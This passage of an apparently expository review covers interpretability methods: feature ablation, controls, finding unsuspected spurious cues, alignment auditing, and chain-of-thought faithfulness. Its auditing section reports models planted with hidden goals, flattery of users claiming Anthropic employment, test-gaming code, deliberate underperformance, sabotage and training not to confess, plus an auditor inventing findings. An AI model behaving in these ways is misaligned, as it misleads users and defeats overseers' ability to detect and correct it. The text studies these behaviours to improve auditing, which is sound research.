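
Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on four language models. When they ablated single SAE features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because they read only the last token of the prompt. They therefore predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

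In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish", with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by an association score barely changed that probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but it fits their overall results.

The gradient reliably predicts an edit's effect only when the edit is fairly small. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's highest observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half. It therefore makes sense to choose features by their gradients and then remove them to measure the effect. The experiments covered only one layer per model and eleven simple tasks, such as naming capitals and doing sums.

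### Checking the intervention itself

Even an intervention can mislead, because it may change more than the cue. Erasing a chest drain from an X-ray can leave a smudge, and the network may respond to the smudge. To control for this, a researcher can erase a patch of the same size where there is no drain, or add a drain to an image without one and check that the diagnosis shifts the other way. The equivalent control for text is an edit of similar length that leaves the cue in place.

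When an experiment edits a model's activations, the control is to push them equally hard along random directions. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this control in a study of models that tailor recommendations to a user's apparent race or gender. It also checks whether an edit affects only its target. In one setting, removing Mistral-7B's gender direction lowered its score for gender-related recommendations by 0.169 but changed the score for race-related ones by only 0.004. But some of the paper's largest effects come from subtracting five times the amount that would remove the direction exactly. That pushes the model past neutral, so the size of these effects doesn't measure how much the model originally relied on the cue.

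The direction for an irrelevant feature can also contain relevant information. Suppose 75% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 25% of an equal number of healthy patients. Then 75% of the images with drains show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. The difference between the average activations for these two sets of images therefore includes half of the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs, so removing the drain direction would also remove evidence of a collapsed lung. To avoid this, researchers can calculate the drain direction separately for patients with collapsed lungs and healthy patients, then average the two. They should then check that the model remains accurate on images without drains.

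The cue and the evidence may sometimes be too entangled to separate fully. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares ways of changing the gender encoded in Llama-2-7B's activations. The method that removed the most information about the original gender also lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying the person's profession, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

Finally, a network may compensate for what a researcher removes, so that a cue seems unimportant when it isn't. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed SAE features that respond to a single word. In 178 of 208 layers tested, this lowered the model's raw score for that word more than removing random features of similar strength did. But the word often kept roughly the same rank among the model's possible words, apparently because other features also encoded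 it. It stayed within twice its old rank for 96–98% of features with one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, and for 62–71% with most SAEs from another family, GemmaScope. The two families were trained on different models, which may explain part of the gap, but Cho and colleagues also found differing results when they compared other SAEs on the same model.

If removing one feature has no effect, a researcher should remove related features together and repeat the test with another SAE. Training a new probe on the edited activations can show whether the information is still there. In the Llama-2-7B experiment, three simpler edits made the model favour words for the new gender in 81–93% of cases, yet new probes still recovered the original gender 89–99% of the time. After such an edit in an early layer, later layers might still use the remaining information.

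The most direct test combines the two kinds of intervention, as Karvonen and Marks did. They neutralised race and gender in the activations, then changed the signs of race or gender in the résumé and compared the decisions again. If the decisions still differ, race or gender still affects them through another route somewhere in the network.

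## Can inspection find an irrelevant feature that nobody suspected?

A researcher can erase a chest drain or neutralise a gender direction only after somebody has thought of drains or gender. An inspector looking for a cue that nobody suspected faces two problems. The available images may not contain the cue, for instance because only one hospital prints a certain tag on its X-rays and the inspector works at another. If the images do contain it, the inspector still has to recognise it, which is easier for a tag than for a slight blur in the background.

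Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether common explanation methods help when nobody suspects the irrelevant feature. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag the engineer doesn't know about.

### Networks with a planted cue

To run the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a cue of their choosing. The networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog. In the training images for one category, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then checked each network with a **spurious score**:

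$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x+c)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr),$$

where *f*(*x*) is the category the network chooses for image *x*, *c* is the cue and *j* is the category that went with the cue in training. To compute it, one takes images without the cue that the network places in other categories, adds the cue, and counts how many move to *j*. If 180 out of 200 move, the score is 0.90. Flawed networks had to score above 0.85. Sound ones had to score below 0.1 for every cue and category.

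Computing the score requires intervening on the cue, so only someone who already knows the cue can do it. The question was whether an inspector without that knowledge could tell the networks apart using three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output. Concept activation (a method called TCAV) measures how strongly a category depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced how the network handles a given image.

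Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures of reliability, each of which compares two sets of explanations:

- *Known cue:* the flawed network's explanations for images with the cue, compared with an ideal explanation that picks out only the cue. High similarity is good.
- *Cause for concern:* the flawed network's explanations for images without the cue, compared with a sound network's. High similarity is bad, because nothing would alert the inspector.
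- *False alarm:* a sound network's explanations for images with the cue, compared with a flawed network's. High similarity is bad, because the sound network would look flawed.

Heat maps were scored on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Heat-map method | Known cue, tag / blur | Cause for concern, tag / blur | False alarm, tag / blur |
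|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

The heat maps picked out the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but failed to pick out the blur even when the researchers knew where to look. They also highlighted the tag for sound networks, which ignored it. On dog photographs with a tag, the heat maps' similarity scores against a map of the tag alone were 0.71 to 0.88 for the flawed networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound ones. So a heat map that highlights a tag is poor evidence that the network relies on it.

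The middle column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps do not reveal an unknown cue, but three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the maps from flawed and sound networks differed. To tell whether the flaw explains this difference, we would need the score for two sound networks, whose maps might differ just as much.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with few false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the flawed networks' results from a sound network's. Training-point ranking worked if the inspector chose an image with the cue and noticed that the top-ranked training images had it too. An automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept isolated the tag in only 25% of images and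 was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people

In a separate study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that classifies dog breeds for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups learned in advance about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings.

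| Explanation shown | Sound network, not warned | Flawed network, not warned | Sound network, warned | Flawed network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the tools led people to clearly reject the flawed network. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have made people less sure of it. The median fell below the midpoint only among people who had both a warning and concept scores.

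### Information that people cannot see

An explanation might contain evidence of a hidden cue that people fail to notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tests this by replacing the person with a trained classifier. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy in this test is the divergence score, and 50% means it found no usable information.

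The most relevant results are for images without the cue, because an inspector may have only those. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on these images, first for the category that appeared with the cue in training and then for the other categories. The dSprites dataset contains flat shapes, and 3dshapes contains coloured solid ones.

| Cue | Heat maps, dSprites | Training examples, dSprites | Heat maps, 3dshapes | Training examples, 3dshapes |
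|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 84% / 59% | 94% / 86% | 100% / 100% | 82% / 62% |
| Vertical stripe | 90% / 69% | 89% / 83% | 99% / 100% | 92% / 84% |
| Noise over the whole image | 86% / 61% | 88% / 71% | 100% / 98% | 91% / 65% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a flawed network almost every time from a heat map of an unrelated shape with no cue in it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would have let a person do the same. The explanations in the earlier study may therefore have contained the information despite the low scores.

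This is more hopeful, but the classifier had a large advantage because it learned from 70 networks that all relied on the same cue as the ones it later classified. Someone inspecting one unfamiliar network for an unknown cue has no such examples. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on a stripe and then use it to classify networks that rely on noise. The task was also much simpler than reading X-rays.

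### Software that proposes cues

Since 2022, researchers have automated more of the search. Language models can now suggest cues and write the code or create the images needed to test them, so a person no longer has to think of every cue.

The ten cues in Ravuru and Srivastava's sentence-pair experiments came from a list of 625 patterns proposed by a language model. The model read small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without the labels. The researchers merged duplicates, had a second model check that each rule's code matched its description, and discarded rules they couldn't repair. The remaining 172 rules then had to predict a label on one part of the data and again on a separate part.

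On online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the same process recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female". It also found cues outside the annotators' categories, such as frequent use of "you". A simpler search for individual words associated with the toxic label found only insults in its top ten, and none of the eight groups.

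Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers used to test reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so the language model can learn the reward model's shortcuts. In the part of the collection about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length or formatting, and they were associated with rejected answers. In mathematics, a teacherly opening was associated with the preferred answer. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161, though refusing may be what a safe model should do there. These are patterns in the data, since the search did not involve any particular reward model.

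A rule in code can count words or headings, but it can't easily detect sarcasm, and it only covers properties of the input. Other methods search inside the network for candidate features. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has named than for acting on known ones. The experiment with professors and nurses fits this view, because a person reading a list of influential features could notice gender without looking for it.

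*ShortcutProbe* (2025) compares inputs that a network puts in the same category even though they belong to different ones. For example, if a network labels some healthy lungs as collapsed, whatever those X-rays share with real cases may be a shortcut. The method doesn't need labels for the shortcut, but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that its results are directions without a readable description. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside an image network depend on each other, then flags concepts that the network uses for a category but that rarely appear with it in unbiased data. It gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. An inspector would still need to know what unbiased data look like.

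### An agent that runs its own experiments

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that suggests a cue that a network may rely on, generates or edits images to test it, and measures the network's response. After reaching a conclusion, the agent creates new images with and without the cue. If the scores don't differ enough, it starts again with a revised idea. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

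The agent was tested on 130 artificial image recognisers, each deliberately built to depend on a feature such as colour, background or the age of a person in the picture. When the dependence was strong, a language-model judge preferred the agent's description to those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In real networks, the agent found that CLIP, which matches images with text, recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to spot pedestrians.

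Ten more recognisers each had two planted cues. When the recogniser responded only if both cues were present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only one of five. Li and colleagues think it stopped after finding the first. If a drain network also responded to a hospital tag, an inspection could likewise find the drain but miss the tag, which the network would still be using.

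The agent also did worse on unusual dependences, such as an apron recogniser that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's expectations limit which dependences it tests for. Every recogniser in the benchmark had a planted cue, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a cue in a recogniser that has none. Such false reports are a concern because in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model asked to find planted absurdities in too many documents invented plausible ones.

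### Auditing exercises

Researchers run similar exercises with language models. They plant a bad behaviour and ask an auditor to find it without saying what it is. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated investigator found a model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. In single runs, the investigator tended to fixate on its early guesses. A second agent held many test conversations that brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review a large number of suspicious conversations to find them.

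Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test with 56 models and 14 behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool, which generates many varied text openings for the model to continue and doesn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%.

Tools that read or change activations helped less. On the easiest kind of model to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with the strongest training against confession they made the auditor slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit overall, but in one case they revealed features about regulation and criticism of government. The auditor then found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without SAEs. Three other tools did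 better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

One behaviour in *AuditBench* is close to a case of an unsuspected cue. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentioned an employer would have seen nothing odd, and none of the activation tools helped. The successful tool made the model write the *user's* messages. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, because its training had been full of them, and this gave the auditor the missing examples containing the cue. The auditor followed up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

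Even good evidence doesn't always lead an auditor to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its SAE features pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models deliberately underperformed. Even after examining the features knowing the answer, the researchers still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

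These success rates are weak evidence of how often an auditor raises false alarms. The auditor in *AuditBench* could make ten guesses per run with no penalty for wrong ones, and every model had something to find. Steering models towards honesty produced false leads, because the models reported faults they didn't have. When the auditor used this steering tool, its success rate fell to 22.3%.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditor used an automated agent to produce about 2,100 test conversations for the exercise, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging hid clear evidence in individual conversations.

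The audit raised no false alarms on two sound models, which is encouraging but weak evidence. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The sabotaging models also did not try to conceal the sabotage, and one model's written reasoning included its goal.

### How many cues can one test?

A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the real cue, but it also produces more false alarms. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 172 rules against three labels, for a total of 516 tests. If no rule had a real connection with any label, about 26 tests would still pass a 5% threshold by chance. If those also had to pass at 5% on separate data, about one would remain. Ravuru and Srivastava also used a stricter procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it reports.

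The same problem arises when a researcher removes cues to see whether a network uses them. Suppose that removing a real cue lowers the network's probability by 3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across images. The table shows how many edited images the researcher needs per cue to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect while keeping the risk of even one false alarm at 5%.

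| Cues tested | False alarms expected at 5% per cue | Threshold per cue for a 5% overall risk | Images needed per cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 275 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 520 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05% | 760 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.0005% | 1,230 |

A researcher with 760 suitable images for each cue can therefore test about 100 cues. The number of images needed per cue grows slowly as the list gets longer, so statistics alone don't rule out a long list. The total work grows much faster, from 76,000 edits for 100 cues to 12.3 million for 10,000. Rare cues are harder to test, because finding 760 images with a cue that appears in 1% of images means searching about 76,000. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical, since 100 simple properties form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The method also can't find a cue that isn't on the list, however many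 images are available.

### When the search finds nothing

A negative result is informative about a cue that was on the list. In the example above, an effect of 3 points would have had an 80% chance of showing up, and a larger effect would have had a higher chance. For a cue that wasn't on the list, how informative a negative result is depends on how often the search finds cues its designers didn't specify.

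Tests with planted flaws help estimate how much a clean search result lowers the chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a network has a serious hidden flaw, and that the search finds 58% of such flaws, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. A flawed network then passes 42% of the time and a sound one always passes, so by Bayes' rule a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to 15%. If the search also flagged one sound network in five, the chance would fall only to 18%. If it found only 22% of flaws, the average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the chance would fall only to 25%, even without false alarms.

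A second clean result from the same search adds less evidence than these figures suggest, because an agent that didn't think of hospital tags the first time may not think of them the second time either. A different method would provide more independent evidence.

Planted flaws may also be unlike real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose flaw developed gradually. And when a search finds nothing, sometimes even its designers can't say why. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate rules on the part of RewardBench2 about following precise instructions, and none passed. They note that the data may have no surface cues, or cues that their rules can't express.

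An inspector can make a clean result more informative by planting cues in copies of the network. For an X-ray network, some copies could rely on a tag, some on a blur, some on a combination of cues, and some on nothing suspicious. A colleague who doesn't know which copy is which would then run the full search on all of them. If the search finds the tags but misses the blurs, a clean result for the original network is some evidence against a hidden tag but almost none against a blur.

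## Can internal signals show whether a step of reasoning is sound?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, an inspector seems to have much less of this searching to do. The inspector still has to establish whether each step is correct and whether it helped to produce the answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

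| The model writes | How it gets its answer | Step correct? | Answer depends on the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The third side is 13" | Adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 | Yes | Yes |
| "The third side is 13" | Recalls 30 from a similar problem | Yes | No |
| "The third side is 16" | Adds 5, 12 and 16 to get 33 | No | Yes |
| "The third side is 16" | Recalls 30 from a similar problem | No | No |

The text in the top two rows can be identical, so a reader can't tell them apart. But the bottom row looks odd, because 5, 12 and 16 don't add up to 30.

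### A graph for every step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect incorrect reasoning steps from the way a model computes them. They replaced each feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder with 131,072 features, at most 128 of which can be active at once. At the last token of each reasoning step, they traced backwards from the model's prediction to find which features and input words had influenced it most. This produces a graph whose nodes are words, features and possible outputs, with each link weighted by the strength of its influence.

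They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely they are linked and how short the path is from input to output. They trained a classifier on labelled steps to detect mistakes from these numbers. The classifier has no information about what the features mean, so it can't check, for example, whether an addition feature is active when the model should be adding.

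The steps came from logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives AUROCs for detecting incorrect steps. The last column gives the share of correct steps that the classifier wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the incorrect ones.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best score from model outputs | Linear probe | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
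| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 80% |

The classifier did best on every task, but even its arithmetic result would be hard to use because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 mistakes but also wrongly flag about 3,660 correct steps.

The graphs' advantage over the linear probe is also less impressive than it looks. On logic and GSM8K, the probe did best when it read the model's initial encoding of the words, before any layer had processed them, so it had probably learned very little. A better probe might have come closer to matching the graphs.

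It is also unclear how much the graphs reflect the mistake itself. On GSM8K, graphs taken just before a step was written predicted its correctness as well as graphs taken after it (both had an AUROC of 0.70). A graph taken before the step can't contain a finished mistake, so the classifier may partly detect that the problem is hard. On arithmetic, the later graphs did better (0.92 compared with 0.86), and the classifier still outperformed other methods among expressions of the same length, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the arithmetic results.

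The classifier did not transfer well between tasks:

| Training data | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| None (best score from model outputs) | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than a simple score from the model's outputs, although GSM8K problems are largely arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of mistake leave different patterns in the graph. If so, an inspector would need labelled mistakes from each kind of task, and these are easiest to get where people can already check the steps another way.

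The researchers also corrected two mistakes by changing single features. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the step's graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model mishandled the leading minus sign in −(5 + 4 × 9) and calculated −1 − 41. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 instead.

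These repairs show that the features influenced what the model wrote. But suppressing multiplication might also stop the model from multiplying when it should, and two chosen cases can't show how often a repair would do more good than harm. The method also takes far more computing power than a probe, so Zhao and colleagues present it as a research tool rather than a practical check.

### Probes for true and false steps

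In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) looked for a simpler signal in the model's attention heads. They collected chains of reasoning that ended in either a true or a false step. For the question of whether coral is an animal or a plant, a true step was that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and a false one was that the polyps photosynthesise using yellow algae. They then applied a separate probe to each head. The best probes classified up to 85% of the steps correctly, and most of the informative heads were in the middle layers.

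They combined the best heads into a single confidence score and used it to guide the model's reasoning. At each step, the model proposes several continuations, and the method keeps those with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,P + \lambda\,C,$$

where *P* is the probability the model gave the step, *C* is the confidence score and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.5, a step with *P* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.9 scores 0.70 and beats a step with *P* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.4, which scores 0.55. This led to more accurate answers on mathematical, symbolic and common-sense questions than taking the most common answer from several attempts.

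The signal is therefore useful, but it may measure truth rather than soundness. The statement about plankton is true whatever comes before it. A probe that detects true statements would also accept "Coral lives in the ocean, so it is an animal", where both parts are true but the second doesn't follow from the first. A test of soundness would have to include such steps. Chen and colleagues tested their score's calibration on final answers, not on individual steps.

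### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A correct chain of reasoning may still have had no effect on the answer. To study this, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which a model's final answer first becomes readable. They gave multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each final answer from only the first part of the reasoning. They did this in three ways:

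- a probe read the activations up to that point
- the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once
- another language model, acting as a monitor, read the text and named the answer it had reached, or replied that it had not reached one

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if it continues without revealing an answer the model is already confident in. To measure this, they compared how fast the methods gained accuracy. A value near 0 means that accuracy from the inside and accuracy from the text rose at about the same rate.

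| Model | Method compared with the monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

In one MMLU example, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer over 90% probability as soon as the prompt ended, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Smaller models in the same family had a smaller gap between the probe's prediction and the written reasoning, probably because the questions were harder for them.

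Linear probes could mislead someone inspecting the model, as with the small networks described earlier. Probes on single tokens performed near chance, and only a probe that combined information from all the tokens so far could recover the answer.

The word "performative" may be too strong. A person who is 90% sure of an answer and checks it anyway isn't pretending. Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from the set-up, because the probe always had to choose an answer while the monitor could decline. The checking also did some good. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux but kept only 97% of its accuracy.

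Some of the text did reflect real changes of mind. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Moments such as backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2, then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. But across all responses, such moments did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's output.

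An answer that can be read from a model's internal signals might still have no influence on what the model does. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this for decisions about whether to use an external tool. In some cases a linear probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering the model's activations along the probe's direction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice.

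So an early internal signal can influence the decision. The written reasoning may still have affected it, because steering might have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. One could test this by giving the altered reasoning to an unsteered copy of the model and seeing which decision it makes.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning alone isn't enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

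- *Causal relevance:* changing a step can change the answer.
- *Causal dependence:* the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- *Completeness:* the text mentions every factor that was critical to the answer.
- *Soundness:* the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

The last condition mixes faithfulness with correctness, which the triangle example separates. In the original 2025 version of the paper, Barez and colleagues counted a text as faithful only if its reasoning was also correct. In the revised version, they acknowledge that a model can reason badly, in which case an accurate account of its reasoning would contain the same mistakes.

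Much of their evidence comes from experiments with hints. In one, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. When the models adopted that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 partly by using features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one.

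These are older models, but Barez and colleagues also examined how people use the text. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the text being faithful. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35.

In reply to the 2025 version, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning text that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out. They took cases where the model had switched to a hinted option without mentioning the hint, and replaced its reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so those answers had depended on the text.

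Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a 13% chance of a mention in each response would be enough to give 89% across 16, and a user normally reads only one. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance for the smaller models. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference as a sign that their measure separates incomplete texts from unfaithful ones, but the chance would also hardly rise if the models mentioned these hints very rarely.

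Their best evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *x* be the question, *c* the original reasoning, and *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ the question and reasoning with the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h,c)-p(x,c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer starts at 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning written with it gives 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points that must come through the text. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

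This shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it gave the real reason. A model that favours an answer because a professor suggested it, and then writes an argument for that answer without mentioning the professor, would pass this test. The written justifications of the biased hiring decisions described earlier could also have passed it. Zaman and Srivastava's results therefore answer the charge that the text has no effect, but not the charge that it omits critical factors.

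Both papers advise combining written reasoning with other tests, and Barez and colleagues still recommend written reasoning for communication and monitoring. They also suggest that it may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the written steps to get the answer. The results on GPQA-Diamond are consistent with this.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, offer some further support for written reasoning. They copied SAE features from runs of a model whose prompt contained worked solutions into runs whose prompt had none. This raised the probability of the right answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The features came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the experiment shows an effect of the worked examples rather than of the model's own steps.

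### Features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning

An inspector might try to follow a model's reasoning by looking for internal features that are active when it reasons. Researchers often find candidates by comparing reasoning with ordinary text, but the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether vocabulary alone could activate such features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they took the 100 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that best separated reasoning from web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into unrelated text.

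Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features by having a language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but strongly activated a feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

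They also explain why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose an activation has a part of size 1 for the word "wait", which often appears in reasoning, and a part that encodes the reasoning itself, spread over 100 directions with a size of 0.1 in each. The two parts have the same overall size. But the penalty that keeps an SAE's list of features short shrinks every entry and removes the smallest. If it subtracts 0.15 from each, the entry for "wait" falls to 0.85 and all 100 entries for the reasoning fall to zero.

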